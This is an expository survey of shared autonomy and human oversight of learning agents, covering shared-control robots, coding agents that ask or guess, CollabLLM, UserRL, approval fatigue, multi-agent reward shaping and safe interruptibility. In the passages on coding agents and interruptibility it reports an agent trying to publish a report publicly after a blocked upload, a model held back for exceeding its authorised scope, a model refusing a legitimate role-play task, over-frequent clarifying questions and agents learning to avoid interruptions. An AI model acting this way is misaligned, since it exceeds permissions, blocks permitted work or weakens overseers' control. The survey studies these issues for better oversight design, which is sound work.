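In *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, Reddy (2018) describes a method he developed with Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. The agent observes the user's command along with readings such as position and speed, and uses deep Q-learning to estimate the value of every action. It does not need a list of possible goals or a model of how the user behaves. The reward combines known requirements, such as avoiding a crash, with the user's feedback on whether the attempt succeeded.

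The agent then carries out the acceptable action most similar to the user's command. An action is acceptable if

$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \geq (1-\beta)\,\big(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}\big)$$

Q_min and Q_max are the values of the worst and best available actions, and β is the tolerance for imperfect commands. The agent permits only the best action when β is 0 and accepts every command when β is 1. Reddy argues for preserving the user's command where possible because people steer by watching the effects of what they do. If the agent keeps ignoring their commands, those commands become less informative.

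At the kerb, crossing has a value of 5, taking the detour 4 and stopping 0. With β at 0.2, an action needs a value of at least 4, so the agent accepts a command to take the detour but not a command to stop. If the learned values do not account for the stop command as a warning, the robot will keep moving. To stop it reliably, an operator therefore needs an override that bypasses this rule.

The rule also depends on the worst action available. Suppose p is 0.7, so crossing is worth −5, the detour 4 and stopping 0. With β at 0.2, only the detour is acceptable. If the designer adds an action worth −100, the cut-off falls from 2.2 to −16.8, and crossing becomes acceptable even though the road is no safer.

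Reddy and his colleagues tested the method with people on two landing tasks. In the game Lunar Lander, the pilot could see the flags marking the landing area but struggled to keep the craft stable. The agent could observe the craft's motion but not the flags. People succeeded much more often with the agent's help than alone.

The other task used a real drone. The pilot had to land on a small pad with the camera pointing at a chosen object, while seeing only the camera's view. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had chosen. Together, they did significantly better than either did alone. In both tasks, the person and the agent had to combine different information, so the results support shared control for that kind of task. They do not show that it helps when one party already knows everything necessary.

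Training took too many attempts for people to supply them all, so Reddy and his colleagues first trained the agent in simulation without a human pilot. This requires a good simulator and a reward that makes sense without the user. In simulated tests, the agent performed better when it explicitly inferred the goal than when it used only the raw commands, so a list of possible goals is still useful if it is correct.

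### Performance and the feeling of control

People may prefer an arrangement that gives them more influence even if it takes more effort. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* with a robot arm that painted over an outline. Their algorithm, ACORD, lets the robot control its path while the user adjusts how it moves along that path. Users changed the brush's height and angle with two sliders as the robot painted.

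To train ACORD, the researchers varied the slider settings at random. A second neural network learned to predict each setting from the robot's behaviour, and the robot earned more reward when the prediction was accurate. This encouraged it to behave in recognisably different ways at different settings. Penalties for leaving the workspace or ceasing to make progress were meant to keep a change of style from preventing the robot from finishing.

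The researchers analysed results from 23 participants, who each painted a house and a heart under three conditions. In the first, they chose one of six fixed styles before the robot began. In the second, a form of shared autonomy, they controlled the height and angle with a joystick while software inferred which of the six styles they wanted and steered towards it. The third was ACORD. The robot followed the same path policy in every condition.

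| Measure | Fixed styles | Shared autonomy | ACORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed that they had control | 30% | 73% | 82% |
| Mental demand | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Accuracy of the shape, after aligning it with the outline | Highest | Lowest overall | In between |

The participants clearly felt more in control with ACORD than with fixed styles, and 83 per cent preferred it. There was only weak evidence that they felt more in control with ACORD than with shared autonomy. Sheidlower and colleagues had expected shared autonomy to give the stronger feeling of control, because its joystick gave more direct control. Some participants described shared autonomy as mentally demanding or too sensitive, while others disliked having to look from the robot to ACORD's sliders on a screen.

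The fixed styles produced the most accurate shapes after the researchers corrected for their position. Without that correction, both adjustable methods covered the outline better, because people could use them to compensate for the drag on the bristles that shifted the fixed-style paintings. Shared autonomy was more accurate than ACORD on the house, but ACORD was more accurate on the heart and overall.

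Some participants in the shared-autonomy condition also used the software in ways its designers had not planned. They painted polka dots by lifting the brush, releasing the joystick and letting the software lower the brush again. A score based only on how closely they traced the outline would count these dots as mistakes, even though the participants meant to paint them.

The study covers a creative task in which a bad stroke does little harm. The designers had chosen the two features that people could adjust. None of the participants controlled the path with ACORD, yet most said they had control over the robot's behaviour. An operator with a slider for the delivery robot's speed might also report having control, even if the robot still decides alone when to cross the road.

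## Language-model agents that must act, ask or stop

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its autonomy depends on its permissions and its training. Permissions limit what the agent can do, and software outside the model enforces them. Training changes what the model tends to do within those limits, including how often it asks a question instead of guessing.

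Suppose a developer at the delivery company tells a coding agent to delete the old robot logs so that the software tests run faster. The log folder contains routine logs, but also records of near misses at road crossings, which the company must keep for its insurer. The company's live server holds more logs. The developer hasn't said what "old" means or mentioned the near misses.

### One task under permissions and training

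A developer might let an agent delete files in a log folder but block its access to the live server. The software then stops the agent from clearing the server's logs, whatever the model has learned. But if the log folder contains records of near misses, the agent can delete them without breaking a rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended.

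The developer could instead insist on approving every command. The agent might then ask to run a script called "clean logs", and the request would show the script's name but not the files it deletes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with a setup script that looks routine. A user who approves the script also authorises any code hidden inside it.

Training can help in cases the rules don't cover. A model that has learned to ask about unclear requests might ask whether to keep the near-miss records. But a learned tendency sometimes fails. If the agent asks in 98 per cent of such cases, a company with 500 of them a year can expect it to delete records about ten times without asking. A rule that protects the near-miss records works every time, provided someone thought to write it.

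| | Agent tends to guess | Agent tends to ask when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| May delete files anywhere | Could lose the near-miss records and the server's logs | Usually asks, but nothing limits the damage when it doesn't |
| May delete files only in the log folder | Could still lose the near-miss records | Usually asks, and cannot touch the server |

An agent trying to finish a task can find routes that its user never considered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving its model Claude. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked the attempt. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026 because it did not reliably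 stay within its authorised scope in tests.

### Five roles for the user

Sheridan and Verplank's scale grades automation by what the computer does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | The log task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on command | The developer names each file to delete |
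| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works with the user, who can take over at any point | The developer edits the script as the agent writes it |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but consults the user about preferences | The agent asks what "old" means, then deletes the files |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the user only for failures, high risks or required approvals | The agent chooses the files, then asks for approval |
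| 5 | Observer | Does everything, with an emergency off switch | The developer reads the activity log afterwards |

The levels describe how independently an agent acts, so a very capable agent can still work at level 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats Feng, McDonald and Zhang's distinction between this autonomy and how well an agent performs on tests. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels for classifying companies' own agents and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

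Permissions work well for enforcing level 4, because software can hold back every deletion until someone approves it. Level 3 depends much more on training, since nobody can list every ambiguity in advance. The levels leave out whether anyone can undo a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval as a design choice and reversibility as a property of the action. With a good backup of the logs, level 5 might be reasonable for this task.

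The roles may be clearer to designers than to users. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced the roles with a simple five-point scale. In the full survey of 203 developers, reported autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work, so a product's level of autonomy may depend largely on who is using it.

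### How a reward for finishing discourages questions

Developers often fine-tune language models with preference learning, scoring each reply on its own. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this reduces a model's incentive to ask for clarification, because a question looks less helpful than an immediate answer even when it may lead to a better result later.

Suppose the coding agent's best guess about which logs to delete is right 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can restore a deleted file. Asking the developer removes all doubt but delays the result by one turn, which multiplies the result's value by a discount factor of 0.95. The agent's expected reward depends on what the designer chose to measure.

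| What earns a reward of 1 | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply deletes the right logs | 0.7 | 0 |
| The tests end up running faster | 1 | 0.95 |
| The right logs end up deleted | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Only the last reward gives the agent a reason to ask. If the reward measures the speed of the tests, the agent gains nothing by asking which logs to delete, because deleting the wrong ones speeds up the tests just as much. Scoring the whole conversation doesn't fix this, because the reward still doesn't depend on which logs the agent deletes.

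Guessing can be better than asking even with the right reward. If the developer has a backup and would correct a wrong guess on the next turn, guessing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985, slightly more than asking. An agent should therefore ask more readily before a permanent action, but it can learn this only if its training includes mistakes it can't reverse.

### CollabLLM: scoring the rest of the conversation

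CollabLLM rewards a reply for what it leads to. For a complete conversation, the reward is approximately

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J$$

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. N is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

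To score one reply, the system lets a simulated user continue the conversation from that point, several times over. The reply's reward is the average

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\ m,\ \text{simulated future})\big]$$

where m is the reply. Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so the system looks only a few turns ahead. Wu and colleagues found that two turns offered a good balance between benefit and expense.

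The token penalty affects long answers more than short questions. If λ were 0.0001, a question and answer totalling 50 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.005, while an unwanted reply of 2,000 tokens would reduce it by 0.2. Because the penalty is capped at 1, tokens beyond the first 10,000 would add nothing to it.

One of the paper's examples resembles the log task. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. The original model writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want, while CollabLLM asks about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's reply. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because one contained the wrong code and the other contained none. The forward-looking reward was much higher for CollabLLM's reply.

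Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulating the user. They compared it with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions. These are the results for the version of CollabLLM that learned from comparisons between its own replies during training.

| Test with simulated users | Original | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
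|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per coding conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5 per cent is an average of relative gains over the instructed model. In coding, the gain was two more successes in every 100, and the small model still failed most of the time. The more useful finding is that CollabLLM improved results while giving users less to read.

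CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model, but it failed to give a direct answer to 28 per cent of clear questions, up from about 10 per cent. J may have contributed to this, because a judge that rewards engagement can give a question a high score even when the user's answer changes nothing.

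No real users took part in the training, but 201 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested the models by writing a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person talked with one of the three models for at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. The model instructed to ask questions was the slowest, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. Some people also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study used only writing tasks, where a clumsy question is merely annoying, so it can't show whether CollabLLM would ask before deleting something important.

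### UserRL: practising on simulated users

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments, most with a language model playing the user. The tasks include booking travel, changing someone's mind and clarifying a vague request. Agents trained in five environments and encountered the other three only in tests.

In one guessing game, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to work out what the user is thinking of. A correct guess earns 1 and each question earns 0, even if it eliminates half the possibilities. Qian and colleagues found that training collapsed when they gave each turn only its own reward, because many useful turns then received no credit.

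Their best method gave every turn in a conversation equal credit and scored the whole conversation as

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

where r_j is the reward at turn j, T is the number of turns and γ is the discount. With γ at 0.9, a correct guess on turn three is worth 0.81, and on turn six 0.59. The agent can therefore benefit from a question that leads to the answer, but it loses a little for every turn it uses.

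An agent with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.57 across the eight environments with this score, and 0.51 when the researchers added up the rewards instead. GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 0.44. Training raised the average of a smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters, from 0.29 to 0.53.

Most of that improvement came from skills other than clarification. In travel booking, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. On vague requests, which test clarification most directly, its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, and an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 1.83. UserRL is good evidence that agents can learn to use a conversation, but weak evidence that they learned to ask better questions about what a user wants.

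People tested the trained agents in two guessing games. In the yes-or-no game, the smaller agent scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user. People treated the game as cooperative and gave extra hints, such as roughly when an event happened. Someone interrupted at work may give fewer hints.

Agents' scores also depend on which model simulates the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested UserRL agents with newer models as the user. On vague requests, the agents scored 1.75 with GPT-5.6 but 1.46 with Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion task, so agents paired with it scored zero on that task regardless of their ability.

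### The price of a needless question

Subtracting a penalty c from the reward for each question is a simple way to discourage needless ones, as with the robot at the kerb. In the log task, if the agent is rewarded for deleting the right files, asking is worth 0.95 − c and guessing is worth 0.7, so the agent asks if c is below 0.25. If its guess is right 97 per cent of the time, it guesses even when c is 0. If the agent is instead rewarded for faster tests, a penalty would only give it another reason not to ask.

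UserRL's environments include some penalties, but the experiments don't show what agents learn from them. In the vague-request task, a question that uncovers a missing detail earns 1, 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the detail's importance. The environment subtracts 0.2 for each extra detail the same question covers, which encourages focused questions. The agents encountered this rule only in testing, and Qian and colleagues set the separate per-turn penalty to zero during training.

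The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a more direct approach from 2025, which rewrites precise requests as vague ones so that the agent practises on both. It trains the agent for productivity, proactivity and personalisation together. The survey reports that the agent learned to ask only when necessary. Including precise requests is sensible, because an agent that sees only vague ones has little reason to learn when a question is unnecessary.

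### Approvals and interruptions in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest published set of measurements of how people supervise such agents. It analyses millions of interactions with the company's own products, including its coding agent, Claude Code. For privacy reasons, the company couldn't inspect the data by hand, so Claude classified much of it.

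People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

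That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions could have other causes. Users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command, whereas users who approve each command can just reject it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Neither figure measures how many mistakes users missed.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

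| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
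| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and describes this as a complement to permissions and human oversight. The figures are consistent with this training having an effect, but Claude was not compared with a model that lacked it. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

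### Approval fatigue

A person who sees too many permission requests may stop reading them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue* and says users can avoid it by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area that takes effort to set up and maintain, or by skipping permission checks altogether.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands may have been safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual commands.

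An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

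Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so 110 would have got past both. Anthropic was testing its own product. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans that month and announced in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

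Independent studies using different kinds of evidence also find that people approve actions too easily. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review would not catch a deleted near-miss record, because the finished code could look correct. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

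*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not give the user enough information; some reports had both problems. Because these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

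In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested whether people with no professional software background could prevent overreach by writing rules in advance. They could write plain-language rules about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting files. According to Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

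Fatigue can also affect training when a system learns from people's approvals. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A system that treats every approval as a preference could stop asking about deletions, just as the delivery robot could gain autonomy from a supervisor who never looked at the screen.

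## Feedback and override in teams of learning agents

Suppose the delivery company has two robots learning on the job in its warehouse. Each robot is part of the other's environment. If one starts using a different aisle, the other's usual route may lead to collisions, even though neither the building nor the second robot's policy has changed. Xiao (2021), in *Reward Shaping in Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such changes make the environment unstable from each agent's viewpoint, so the standard guarantees of reinforcement learning no longer hold. The same problem arises when one agent learns to supervise another, as in UniIntervene++.

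Training a team adds a difficulty, because feedback on the whole team doesn't show which agent earned it. If a trainer presses "good" after a shift in which one robot moved forty boxes and the other blocked a doorway, both robots receive the same praise.

### Who earned the reward

Working out which agent's actions led to a result is called *credit assignment*. One solution is to give each agent a *difference reward*, which compares the team's score with the score it would have had without that agent's contribution:

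$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

Here G is the team's score, a_i is what agent i did, a_{-i} is what all the others did, and d_i is a neutral action such as standing aside.

Suppose three robots deliver ten parcels in total. Robot C delivers only one of them and blocks a narrow pavement. Without Robot C, the other two would have delivered twelve.

| Robot | Parcels delivered | Team total without it | Difference reward |
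|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 12 | −2 |

A shared team reward would give all three robots 10, and a count of parcels would still give C a reward of 1. Only the difference reward reflects the harm C did. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the robot's own actions, so if the others' actions are fixed, a robot can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's score.

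Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They note that each can significantly improve what a team learns, but that shaping requires knowledge of the particular task.

Difference rewards need not add up to the team's total reward. If a crate is worth 20 to the team and takes two robots to lift, removing either robot leaves nothing, so each has a difference reward of 20. Someone also has to estimate what would have happened without each robot. A simulator can rerun the shift with that robot removed, but a human trainer has to imagine how it would have gone. The trainer could answer a narrower question, such as whether the team would have done better if robot C had stood aside, but would then have to answer one for every robot.

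Xiao's method AREL does not use such judgements. It takes a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode and learns to distribute it over the earlier steps, using the recorded states of all the agents. In one simulated task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. When two agents were close to the same landmark, the learned reward was higher if they headed for different ones. AREL helps a team learn from a late reward, but it cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

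### A bonus that changes the game

A trainer who knows exactly what each robot did can still have trouble deciding how to reward it, because the value of a robot's action depends on what its partner does. Suppose two robots can each choose to lift a heavy crate or carry small loads. Each cell gives the first robot's reward, then the second's.

| | Second robot lifts | Second robot carries small loads |
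|---|---|---|
| **First robot lifts** | 10, 10 | −2, 4 |
| **First robot carries small loads** | 4, −2 | 4, 4 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy π^i,

$$v^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) \leq v^i(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}_*)$$

where v^i is agent i's expected return, the star marks the equilibrium policies and −i means all the other agents. The game has an equilibrium in which both robots lift and another in which both carry small loads. (There is also an unstable one in which each lifts half the time.) The first pays better, but a robot that tries to move there alone falls from 4 to −2.

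If the partner lifts with probability q, lifting is worth

$$10q - 2(1-q) = 12q - 2$$

on average, which is more than 4 only if q is above 0.5. Two robots that try lifting less than half the time while exploring can therefore teach each other to carry small loads.

A trainer who wants the crates moved might change the game by adding a bonus of 7 for lifting. Lifting together is then worth 17 and lifting alone is worth 5, while carrying small loads is still worth 4. Each robot now does better by lifting, whatever its partner does, so carrying small loads is no longer an equilibrium.

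The result looks good as long as both robots work. But if one robot's gripper breaks, the other will go on lifting alone, because its training reward for doing so is 5 even though its task reward is −2. A bonus of 5 would be safer. Lifting alone would then be worth 3, so both equilibria would survive, but lifting would be worthwhile with only a 1 in 12 chance of finding a partner. Any bonus above 6 removes the small-loads equilibrium. To calculate that threshold, the trainer needs the rewards in the table, and may not know them in a real warehouse.

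### What shaping preserves

Potential-based shaping, which leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged, avoids this problem. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the single-agent proofs to several agents and showed that such shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of the original game.

This follows from the single-agent result. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a stable environment. Shaping changes the return of each of its policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best replies to the others don't change. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are best replies to one another, so the equilibria don't change either. This holds even if each agent has its own potential.

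But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the robots will reach. Suppose each robot first drives to the crate or to the small loads, then starts work there. The trainer gives the place beside the crate a potential of 7, and γ is 0.95. A robot receives 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 for arriving and loses 7 one step later, which is also worth 6.65 after discounting. The choices are therefore worth what they were worth without shaping:

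- going to the crate and finding a partner: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- going to the crate alone: 0.95 × −2 = −1.9
- going to the small loads: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8.

Early in training, however, a robot may have recorded the reward of 6.65 for arriving but not yet the loss that follows. This draws both robots to the crate, where they are more likely to meet and learn that lifting it together is rewarded. A potential beside the small loads could just as easily draw them into the worse equilibrium.

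A single agent overcomes a misleading potential with enough further learning, but a team may never recover, because once both robots carry small loads, neither gains by changing alone. Potential-based shaping therefore gives a trainer more lasting influence over a team than over a single agent, although it changes neither the goal nor the set of equilibria.

Xiao tested potential-based advice in simulated games in which agents chased prey, covered landmarks or misled an opponent. Agents learned to cover all the landmarks only when they had the advice. In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues object that such advice has to come from an expert who knows the whole problem beforehand, and that it stays fixed while the other agents change their behaviour.

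### Following an adviser for a while

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues instead let each agent consult an adviser during training. The adviser can be a set of rules, a trained policy or a system that is still learning, and its advice may be wrong. In one of their motivating examples, agents learning to help fight wildfires take advice from the physics-based models that fire services already use, which are useful but often inaccurate.

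At each step, an agent takes the adviser's action with probability ε′, a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action it values most. Both probabilities fall steadily during training, much as β did in Knox and Stone's control sharing. The agent learns from

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s, \mathbf{a}) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s', \mathbf{a}')\big]$$

where α is the learning rate and **a** is the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents together. Each robot therefore keeps separate values for lifting with a partner and lifting alone. During training, it sees every agent's actions and rewards, and keeps a copy of the others' estimates to predict what they will do next.

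This approach needs many more values per state in large teams. Two robots with two actions each need four, while ten robots with five actions each need nearly ten million. The researchers also give versions with neural networks, including one in which agents can act without information about the others after training.

A second algorithm tests the adviser beforehand by estimating the reward each agent would receive if all of them followed the advice. Advice to a team has to be judged as a whole because the value of one agent's instruction depends on what the others are told. In the lifting game, an instruction to lift is worth 10 to each robot if both receive it, but −2 to a robot that receives it alone.

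The test can set the starting value of ε′:

$$\varepsilon'_0 = \frac{CR - RCR}{MCR - RCR}$$

CR is the total reward with the adviser, RCR is the total with a random adviser, and MCR is the highest possible total. If the robots average a reward of 7 per turn with the adviser and 4 with a random one, and the maximum is 10, they start by following the adviser half the time.

This is a sensible way to avoid trusting a useless adviser, but it uses the same number in every situation, including those where the advice is bad. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues mention a fire model that performs poorly in extreme downslope winds. An agent with an ε′ of 0.5 would follow that model as often in those winds as on a calm day. Knox and Stone's weight could at least differ between situations, because it depended on where a trainer had recently given feedback.

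The paper proves that agents using the first algorithm converge to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, and it reports that the method performs well even with poor advice. It assumes that consulting the adviser takes no time or effort. That may be true when the adviser is a fire model but not when it is a warehouse manager, so the method doesn't determine when a team should interrupt a person.

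### One person judging a pair

Verma and Acar, in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, tested feedback from a real person on a pair of learning agents. In their video game, Space Cannons, two agents each control a gun and must shoot down descending spaceships. Each ship takes 160 hits, which is nearly impossible for one gun alone. The game rewards agent i with

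$$R_i = 20 \times \big(1 - |c_1 - c_2|\big) \times c_i$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the two agents' shares of the hits. With equal shares, each agent earns 10. With 75 and 25 per cent, they earn 7.5 and 2.5, so the pair's total falls from 20 to 10.

A volunteer watched the agents and pressed a key when they cooperated, which added 1 to the reward. Verma and Acar slowed the game down, paused it briefly after each kill and let the volunteer take breaks. The volunteer gave feedback in the first 60 of 150 games. The researchers saved the agents after every ten games and let each saved copy continue without feedback, so they could compare different amounts of feedback without repeating the session.

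Copies with 10 or 20 games of feedback performed much like agents without any. Performance improved at 30 games, and the copy with 60 earned nearly twice the average reward of agents trained alone. All the copies came from one session with one volunteer, so the results show that feedback can help a pair cooperate, but not how much feedback other people would need to give.

The key press rated the pair as a whole, so neither gun could learn from it alone what it had done right. The game's own reward provided much of that information because it depended on each agent's hits. In a warehouse with no record of each agent's contribution, the same praise might be much harder to learn from. The bonus was also an ordinary added reward, like the 7 for lifting, so it was not guaranteed to preserve the game's equilibria, although in this case it encouraged what the game already rewarded.

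In a separate experiment, two volunteers played the game without talking to each other, and the agents learned from recordings of their play. Agents that drew half their training data from the recordings did somewhat better than agents trained without them. Agents that used only the recordings failed to learn to cooperate, perhaps because they never saw what to do in situations the players had avoided.

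### The trainer as a teammate

A person can also judge a team while being a member of it. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) extends preference learning to this case. The person acts alongside the agent, then compares pairs of clips of what they did together. The agent has to learn both what the person wants and how the person is likely to behave.

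The researchers vary how many plans the person is willing to follow and how long the agent can observe the person's real actions during training. In the easiest case, the person follows one plan and the agent sees it throughout training.

Twenty people played a cooking game with a helper agent under two conditions. They either followed a fixed plan or chose their own actions and were expected to adapt to the helper. All 20 completed the task with the plan, taking 46 seconds on average, compared with 93 when adapting. The paper's other timings are not all consistent, but people were faster with the plan in those too. When people were expected to adapt, six picked up a bowl that the helper had passed to them, and only two of these finished. The ten who ignored it and fetched their own bowl all finished.

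Participants found adapting more mentally demanding than following a fixed plan, but the screen highlighted the next planned action in red when they had a fixed plan. The study therefore compares following instructions with deciding what to do, and gives little evidence about whether people with a plan of their own would work better with a learning agent.

The learning experiments simulated all human input. A trained policy acted as the human partner, and a script compared the clips using a reward the researchers had chosen. In one task, the simulated person controlled the front joint of a running robot and the agent controlled the back joint. The agents did best when their partner had one plan and they could observe it throughout. They did worse when the partner picked one of three plans at random in each episode, and performance dropped sharply once they could no longer see the partner's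 real actions.

At that point, the software replaced the missing actions with random ones. Random actions are a very poor model of a person, so the drop shows that an agent needs some model of its teammate, but not that it needs to watch the teammate throughout training. Bhambri and colleagues leave better models to later work and describe the easiest case as a loose upper bound on performance.

### Stopping one agent affects the others

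Q-learning can keep a single agent from learning to avoid interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) show in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents in a team can still learn to avoid interruptions, even if every agent uses such an algorithm.

In one example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions to follow closely, even though Bob himself never intervenes. Adam's controls still work, but if the road is icy he may no longer dare to use them.

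Interruptions can also affect which equilibrium a team reaches. Suppose the second warehouse robot would choose to lift 90 per cent of the time. A cautious operator interrupts it on half of all turns, before it chooses, and sends it to carry small loads, so it lifts only 45 per cent of the time. For the first robot, the value of lifting falls from 12 × 0.9 − 2 = 8.8 to 12 × 0.45 − 2 = 3.4. This is less than the 4 for small loads, so it stops lifting. The second robot then finds no partner at the crate and stops too. If the operator later ends the interruptions, both robots may go on carrying small loads.

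The first robot makes this mistake because it records only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such an agent an *independent learner*. A *joint-action learner* also records what its partner did, so it keeps a value of 10 for lifting together and −2 for lifting alone, no matter how often the operator steps in.

The standard for single agents requires the learned policy to be optimal, but the best policy in a team depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by two conditions. The agents must continue to try every action in every state, and interruptions must not affect what an agent learns from a given step:

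$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t)$$

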